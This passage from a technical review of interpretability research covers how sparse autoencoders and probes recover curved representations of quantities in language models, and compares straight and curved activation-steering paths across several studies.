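Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) also warn, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, that training might assign more and more of a sparse autoencoder's limited features to common curves instead of rarer concepts. One feature is enough for something that is simply present or absent, but each feature added to a curve can cover a smaller stretch and reduce the loss a little more.

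Their model makes this precise. It assumes that the ith most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a concept falls as n^−β when the autoencoder gives it n features. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the number of features N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 6.8 times as many concepts. In a simulation where just one very common concept was a curve, a dictionary of 100 million features found about 3 million concepts.

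Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real representations, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. Their small autoencoders kept adding features to represent a circle until they had used dozens, and they used thousands for some other shapes. But when the points also varied in distance from the origin, the autoencoders stopped after a few features. Real representations may well vary in this way, since the days of the week in GPT-2 form a shape closer to a cone than a circle.

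Gurnee and colleagues offer the character count as a counterexample, because its tuning curves stayed similar across crosscoders of different sizes. This is good evidence for one quantity in one model, although the features that split by line width also take up space in a dictionary. If the start of the line keeps the ranges stable, the result may not extend to a closed loop such as the days of the week, which has no fixed starting point.

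#### Capture, shattering and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested a broader range of concepts and distinguished three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the subspace that contains the curve, and the same group is active at every point. In shattering, different features cover different stretches of the curve with almost no overlap. In dilution, many overlapping features are active, and no small group can reconstruct the whole curve.

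They first tried artificial data whose structure they knew. They mixed 48 shapes, including circles, helices and line segments, in a 128-dimensional space, and trained autoencoders with 512 features on the result. Capture worked best with about four features active at a time. Fewer led to shattering, and many more led to dilution.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The autoencoders had 8 or 16 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, with 64, 128 or 256 active at once. They kept only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added features one by one, each time choosing the feature that explained the largest share of the remaining variance. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the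 concept occupied, which puts these autoencoders in the dilution regime.

Individual features often had smooth, local tuning curves, but some were harder to interpret. When the quantity was a year, most autoencoders learned some features for the decade and others that tracked the last digit and so repeated every ten years. A feature that responds to 1964, 1974 and 1984 has no single preferred value and makes sense only together with the decade features.

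The features that belong to one curve therefore have to be found as a group. Engels and colleagues had grouped features whose decoder vectors point in similar directions, but features that cover distant parts of a curve can point in very different ones. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, then fit the Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

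probability of a pattern ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ + Σ hᵢ·sᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often each feature is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features. Either positive or negative links can identify a group. Links are positive between features that jointly span a curve and negative between features that divide it between them, since in the second case one feature tends to be inactive when another is active.

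In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, these links and a simpler measure of how often features are active together separated the groups most clearly. Similarity between decoder vectors failed to separate them. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one for imprecision and measurement error in scientific text. The first test was small, and Bhalla and colleagues consider the method a workaround. Features that respond to several unrelated things blur the links, so the method can miss curves or merge them.

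### Letting the probe choose what to predict

If researchers already know the quantity, they can fit its curve without a sparse autoencoder. The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced, extends ordinary linear regression. A standard probe for the year tries to predict the year z itself. Modell's probe also chooses a smooth function f(z) to predict, minimizing

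Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)²

plus penalties for large weights and for a wiggly f. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which stops the probe from choosing a constant. After finding the best function, it looks for another that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A second regression then finds the direction uₖ in which the activations move as each function changes. Together, these give the curve:

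φ(z) = f₁(z)·u₁ + f₂(z)·u₂ + …

If the values lie on a straight line, the probe can predict only one function of them, however uneven their spacing, whereas on a half circle it can predict two, a sine and a cosine. Counting the functions that the probe can predict on new data therefore distinguishes a bend from uneven spacing, which a plot of average errors couldn't do.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B with Gurnee and Tegmark's data, including 29,503 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020. In every layer, the most predictable function was almost exactly the release year, so Gurnee and Tegmark's linear readout was correct, but it was only the first of several predictable functions. In layer 16, Modell rotated the first five so that each was close to zero over most of the range. The rotated functions roughly separated the decades, with R² scores from 0.34 to 0.44 on new examples.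 For 17,381 places in the United States, some functions were easier to predict than latitude or longitude, and after rotation many of them picked out individual states. This supports Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture that the model represents places and dates by their closeness to many reference points.

The neat decades and states are partly a product of the rotation, which favours functions close to zero almost everywhere. They don't show that the model has a separate feature for each decade. The method also assumes that the quantity is independent of everything else in the activations. Release dates don't meet this assumption because musical genres and film styles change over time, so some of the extra dimensions may represent style instead of the year. For the largest models, the probe may need tens of thousands of examples. With fewer, Modell recommends reducing the activations with PCA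 first, which could discard directions that matter for the quantity but have little variance.

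## Steering a quantity: straight lines and curved paths

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. If a quantity lies along a magnitude direction, we can steer it by adding a multiple of that direction. With v(s) = b + s·u, adding 3u turns 4 into 7 and 40 into 43. If the values are unevenly spaced along the line, the same vector changes them by different amounts, but adding more of it still gives a larger value. On a logarithmic line, for example, it multiplies each value by a fixed factor. On a curve, the same vector can raise one value and lower another.

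### Straight edits on a circle

Put two values on a circle of radius R, an angle φ apart. Measured from the axis halfway between them, their coordinates are (R cos(φ/2), R sin(φ/2)) and (R cos(φ/2), −R sin(φ/2)). A straight path from one to the other keeps the first coordinate fixed while the second passes through zero, so the norm at the midpoint is

R·cos(φ/2)

Seven weekdays spaced evenly around a circle of radius R are 51.4° apart. Halfway along a straight path from Monday to Tuesday, the norm falls only to 0.90R, but halfway from Monday to Thursday it falls to 0.22R. With twelve months, a straight path from January to July passes through the centre, which is equally far from every month. If length represents how strongly a feature is present, as in Olah's account, an activation near the centre contains little evidence for any value.

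The straight path also moves unevenly through the angles. On the way from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday are each the closest day for only 14% of the path. Along the circle, each would be closest for a third of the path.

If the curve bends through more dimensions, a straight path can skip the values in between. In the ten-value place code, the halfway point between 1 and 10 is (d₁ + d₁₀)/2. There, the features that peak at 1 and 10 are half active, and those that peak at 4 and 7 are inactive. A later layer that reads these features would receive evidence for both ends of the range and none for the middle. But a layer that projects the activation onto d₁ + 4d₄ + 7d₇ + 10d₁₀ would read 5.5, the halfway value. The same edit can therefore produce a jump or a smooth change, depending on how the model reads the quantity.

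Adding the same vector repeatedly moves an activation along a straight line, not around a circle. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday once to Monday gives Tuesday, but after five additions the activation has only reached the angle for Wednesday, and its norm has grown to 4R. Further additions turn it towards the direction of the added vector, a quarter of the way from Wednesday to Thursday, but never past it. If the model normalizes the result, adding more of the vector then changes almost nothing. To move every day forward by one, the edit has to rotate the activation, as Haiku's boundary heads do with counts.

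Researchers often build a steering vector by averaging the differences between paired examples. On an evenly spaced magnitude direction, every difference for "one more" is the same vector u, so averaging loses nothing. Around the circle of weekdays, the seven one-day steps add up to zero, so their average is also zero and can't move the model one day later. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found, across 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants, that vectors steered Llama 2 7B Chat more reliably when the differences between examples pointed in similar directions. These behaviours aren't scalar quantities, but checking how closely the differences align could also indicate whether a single vector is likely to work for a quantity.

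### Replacing one count with another

Gurnee and colleagues avoided these problems when they shifted where Haiku breaks a line. They replaced the average activation for the current character count with the average for a target count, within a six-dimensional subspace. They made a separate edit for each target count, which moved the activation to the new part of the curve and left the rest of the token's vector unchanged. The model never outputs the count, so the edit had to work through the later steps that compare the count with the line width and the length of the next word.

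Each of these edits works only from its own starting point. On the idealized six-dimensional curve with 180 positions, the vector from 42 to 52 has a length of 0.73R. Adding it to the point for 92 would give the point for 102 if the count were represented by a magnitude direction. Instead, the result is 1.02R from the point for 102, which is further than the activation was before the edit. The nearest count is 85, so the edit lowers the count by seven characters instead of raising it by ten.

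The experiment in Haiku shows that the count can be replaced, but not that steering has to follow the curve. The edit replaces one average with another, which would also work if the counts lay on a straight line. To learn whether the path matters, researchers have to test intermediate points along it.

### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model simple addition problems, such as which day comes four days after Monday, or how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and Bob is five years older. The answers were weekdays, months, letters from C to Z, or ages from 10 to 100.

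They took activations at the last token in layer 28, a few layers before the output, and reduced them to 64 principal components. They then averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces joined end to end, through the averages. For weekdays and months, the spline closes into a loop.

They then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens combined. Taking the square root of each probability turns the list into a vector of length one. The distance between two such vectors, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no nonzero entries in common. The second curve passes through the average output for each answer, so it shows how the model's predictions normally change from one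 value to the next.

For up to 50 pairs of values per task, Wurgaft and colleagues marked 50 points on the spline and 50 on the straight line between the same two averages. They placed each point into the model's activations on 16 prompts and averaged the outputs. Along the spline, probability moved from each value to its neighbour, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, whereas along the straight line it jumped between values that weren't neighbours. They call this jumping teleportation. Near the middle of the line, tokens outside the list sometimes got more probability than any single answer.

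A path's score measures how far its outputs are from the curve of natural outputs. The overlap between two outputs p and q is Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 1 if they are identical, and the distance between them is the negative logarithm of this overlap. The score is the sum of the distances from the curve at the path's 50 points, so a lower score means a more natural path.

| Answers | Number of values | Score along the spline | Score along the straight line |
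|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 12 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 24 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 91 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight line scores about 2.8 times as high on average, but the practical difference varies between tasks. Dividing the scores by 50 gives a typical overlap with natural outputs. For ages, the overlap is about 0.90 along the spline and 0.76 along the line. For weekdays, it is 0.99 and 0.98, so the straight path also stays close to natural outputs on average. But an average over the whole path can hide a stretch in the middle where the overlap is low.

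The same researchers also steered the position of a car in a small recurrent network that predicts video frames of the car in a valley. Moving in a straight line between the activations for two positions produced blurred or ambiguous images of the car, while following the fitted curve moved it smoothly up the hill. They report a correlation of 0.99 between distances on the activation and output curves. The correlation is weaker evidence than the images because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for position from the activations' distances to points on the activation curve.

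### Working backwards from the outputs

If the activation curve matters for the output, a search for activations that produce natural outputs should find ones near that curve. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this by choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and adjusted ten control points of a smooth path, using only the first 32 of the 64 components, to minimize the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the chosen ones.

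They used an R² score to measure how closely the resulting path followed the activation spline, and scored the straight line for comparison. Before steering, they also measured how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve. The table shows both results.

| Answers | R² of the path found by the search | R² of the straight line | Correlation for distances along the spline | Correlation for straight distances |
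|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The search recovered much of the curve for three of the tasks, even though many activations could give the same output. The fit for ages is clearly weaker, although distances along the age curve match the outputs almost perfectly. Ten control points may be too few to follow a curve through dozens of averages, or the model may produce ordered ages from activations well away from the natural curve. This result doesn't show which explanation is right.

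For months, letters and ages, the search also included a small penalty on paths whose norm strayed from a steady change between the norms of the two endpoints. This penalty favours curved paths, because the norm along a straight line between two vectors that point in different directions always falls below that steady change. The search for weekdays had no such penalty and still reached 0.77, so the penalty can't explain the whole effect.

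### How much of the gain comes from the curve?

The two kinds of steering differed in how much of the activation they replaced, as well as in the shape of the path. For the straight line, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, while for the spline they replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Steering along the straight line therefore also erased information specific to the prompt, which alone could make the outputs less natural. It also differs slightly from the usual method of steering, which adds a vector to the existing activation.

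Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, removed this difference by confining both paths to 64 components. They used the same four tasks and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The straight line and the spline then scored almost the same, at 0.101 each for weekdays and 0.112 and 0.115 for months. The spline was slightly more natural for letters, and the straight line for ages. (These scores are on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues.)

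This seriously challenges the claim that curvature explains the gain, but it isn't decisive, because both paths often failed to steer. At the end of the weekday paths, the model's top prediction was the target day for only 29% of pairs, and fewer than 5% of the points along the way had any weekday as the top prediction. A path that barely changes the model's output can score well because the original output is natural, so the score is informative only alongside a measure of whether the edit reached its target.

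Even the original result mostly concerns the route between values, because the straight and curved paths both end at the average for the target value. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" can substitute that average directly. The route matters for partial edits, or for values that have no average of their own.

A further comparison would join each average to the next with a straight segment. Between neighbouring weekdays on a circle, the norm dips by only 10%, so this path should also go through the days in order. If it worked as well as the spline, most of the spline's benefit would come from using the intermediate averages in order rather than from curving smoothly between them.

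### Learning a path without labels

Fitting a spline requires activations labelled with their values and a known order for joining the averages. Wurgaft and colleagues could recover the order of weekdays and months from their angles in the first two principal components, but they still needed labels to compute the averages. For ages and letters, they had to supply the order too. Both are easy to get for a character count, but many quantities don't come with a list of correct values.

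Oozeer and colleagues try to find a path for steering by learning which activations produce similar outputs. They train a small encoder network to map each activation to a point, so that distances between points match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. They then search for a geodesic, which is the shortest path between two activations when length is measured in the encoder's space. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekday names, but it doesn't need a label for each prompt or the order of the answers.

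For weekdays, the encoder produced almost the same paths as an exact calculation of how each small change in the activation affects the output. Points on the two sets of paths differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. The exact calculation took about three minutes of GPU time per path, compared with 30 seconds for the encoder.

| Answers | Naturalness score, spline → learned path | Probability of target at the end, spline → learned path | Share of in-between values visited, spline → learned path |
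|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 → 0.009 | 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.37 → 0.63 |
| Months | 0.115 → 0.046 | 0.13 → 0.47 | 0.82 → 0.50 |
| Letters | 0.023 → 0.035 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.59 → 0.28 |
| Ages | 0.208 → 0.531 | 0.14 → 0.79 | 0.95 → 0.14 |

The learned path gives the target a higher probability on every task. It stays closer to natural outputs than the spline does for weekdays and months, but strays further from them for letters and ages. On ages, only 14% of the values between the start and the target become the model's top prediction at any point along the learned path.

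The distance that the method minimizes probably causes these jumps. If the outputs for ages 20, 50 and 80 have nothing in common, the Hellinger distance between any two of them is 1, so 50 is no closer to 20 than 80 is. The shortest path between two such outputs gradually lowers the probability of one age while raising that of the other, without passing through the ages in between. Its length is a quarter of the circumference of a unit circle divided by √2, or π/(2√2) ≈ 1.11. The learned paths for ages averaged 1.10 in length, almost exactly this value, compared with 8.14 for the spline. A path that makes each age the top prediction in turn has to be long, though Oozeer and colleagues interpret the spline's greater length as overshooting.

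Oozeer and colleagues' comparison also has the opposite imbalance from the earlier one. The learned path replaced all 4,096 entries of the activation, while the straight line and the spline changed only 64 components. When they trained encoders within the same 64 components, none of the versions they tested steered the model better than the straight line. They acknowledge that the learned path's advantage in reaching the target comes partly from replacing more of the activation. Running the straight line and the spline in the full space would show how much of the advantage comes from this difference.

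### Changing a mean without changing the spread

A steering edit can produce the intended value and still disturb something else. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Shape of Beliefs*, using quantities that a model infers from its prompt. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, so its predictions had a measurable mean and standard deviation.

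Sarfati and colleagues collected activations for means from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and these formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation with the mean fixed at 500 gave another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. They then took final-layer activations for a mean of 300 and steered them towards 700, aiming for a mean of 500 on the way. Moving in a straight line between the average activations raised the mean but also made the predicted distribution much wider. Following a spline through the average activations raised the mean while keeping the standard deviation close to 100.

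The widening doesn't follow from averaging alone. A model turns its final activation into a score for each token, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. For an exact normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score for the number x is −(x − μ)²/2σ². Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives

−(x − 500)²/2σ² − 200²/2σ²

The last term is the same for every number, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The result is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the original spread. Averaging the two sets of probabilities instead would give a standard deviation of about 224. Final-layer activations determine the scores almost directly, so the wide outputs suggest that the model's scores depart from the ideal shape, perhaps by flattening out for numbers far from the mean. The harm done by a straight edit therefore depends on both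 the curve and how the model turns activations into outputs.

Steering with directions from probes also changed the spread of the outputs. Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier with one weight vector for each mean and added the difference between the vectors for 700 and 300, which pushed the outputs away from a standard deviation of 100. Blending the weight vectors in proportions that changed along the path held the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. Classifiers trained to separate two neighbouring means also worked only near those means, so a direction that works well for reading a quantity in one part of its range may not work for reading or steering it elsewhere.

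The model doesn't always keep the spread of its predictions fixed, although doing so is a reasonable goal when steering. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A wide distribution is therefore part of the model's normal response to a sudden change, so which path counts as natural depends on whether we compare it with stable beliefs or changing ones.

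Controlling two quantities together also takes more data than controlling each separately. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one spline for the mean and one for the standard deviation, then added their displacements to predict activations for other combinations, but the predictions didn't match the measured averages. Wurgaft and colleagues taught Llama a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words through examples in the prompt, then fitted a whole surface to the activations. Moving along one coordinate of this surface changed the position on the grid in one direction and had little effect on the other. The fit needed an average activation for every cell, and each added quantity multiplies the number of cells.

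### When a straight edit is enough

Curved representations don't always need curved edits. Hindupur and colleagues controlled Qwen's comparisons by moving activations within a flat plane, even though its number representations also form a curve. Heinzerling and Inui steered birth years along straight directions, and the years changed roughly in order, though with plateaus and side effects on death years. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the weekday experiment, acknowledges in its summary, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, that straight steering works when the concept lies on a straight line. The Qwen result shows that it can also work when the values lie on a curve but the model reads them along a straight direction.

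The length of the edit matters too. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the harm from adding a vector as growing with the distance between the steered activation and the region where natural activations lie. On a circle, this distance is small for short edits. The midpoint of a straight path across 20° is inside the circle by only 1.5% of the radius. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) compared straight steering with a method that follows a curved path, using artificial activations spread over patches of a sphere. The curved method's advantage grew as they made the sphere smaller and therefore more sharply curved.

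Haiku's character count would allow a sharper test because the model uses the count without outputting it. Researchers could move the activation in a straight line from the average for one count to the average for another and measure the probability of a newline. If later layers match the activation against the whole curve, the count should jump during long edits. On the idealized six-dimensional curve, the midpoint between counts of 20 and 50 is still nearest to 35, but the midpoint between 20 and 60 is closer to both ends than to 40. If the model reads the count along one direction, the count should change smoothly in both cases.
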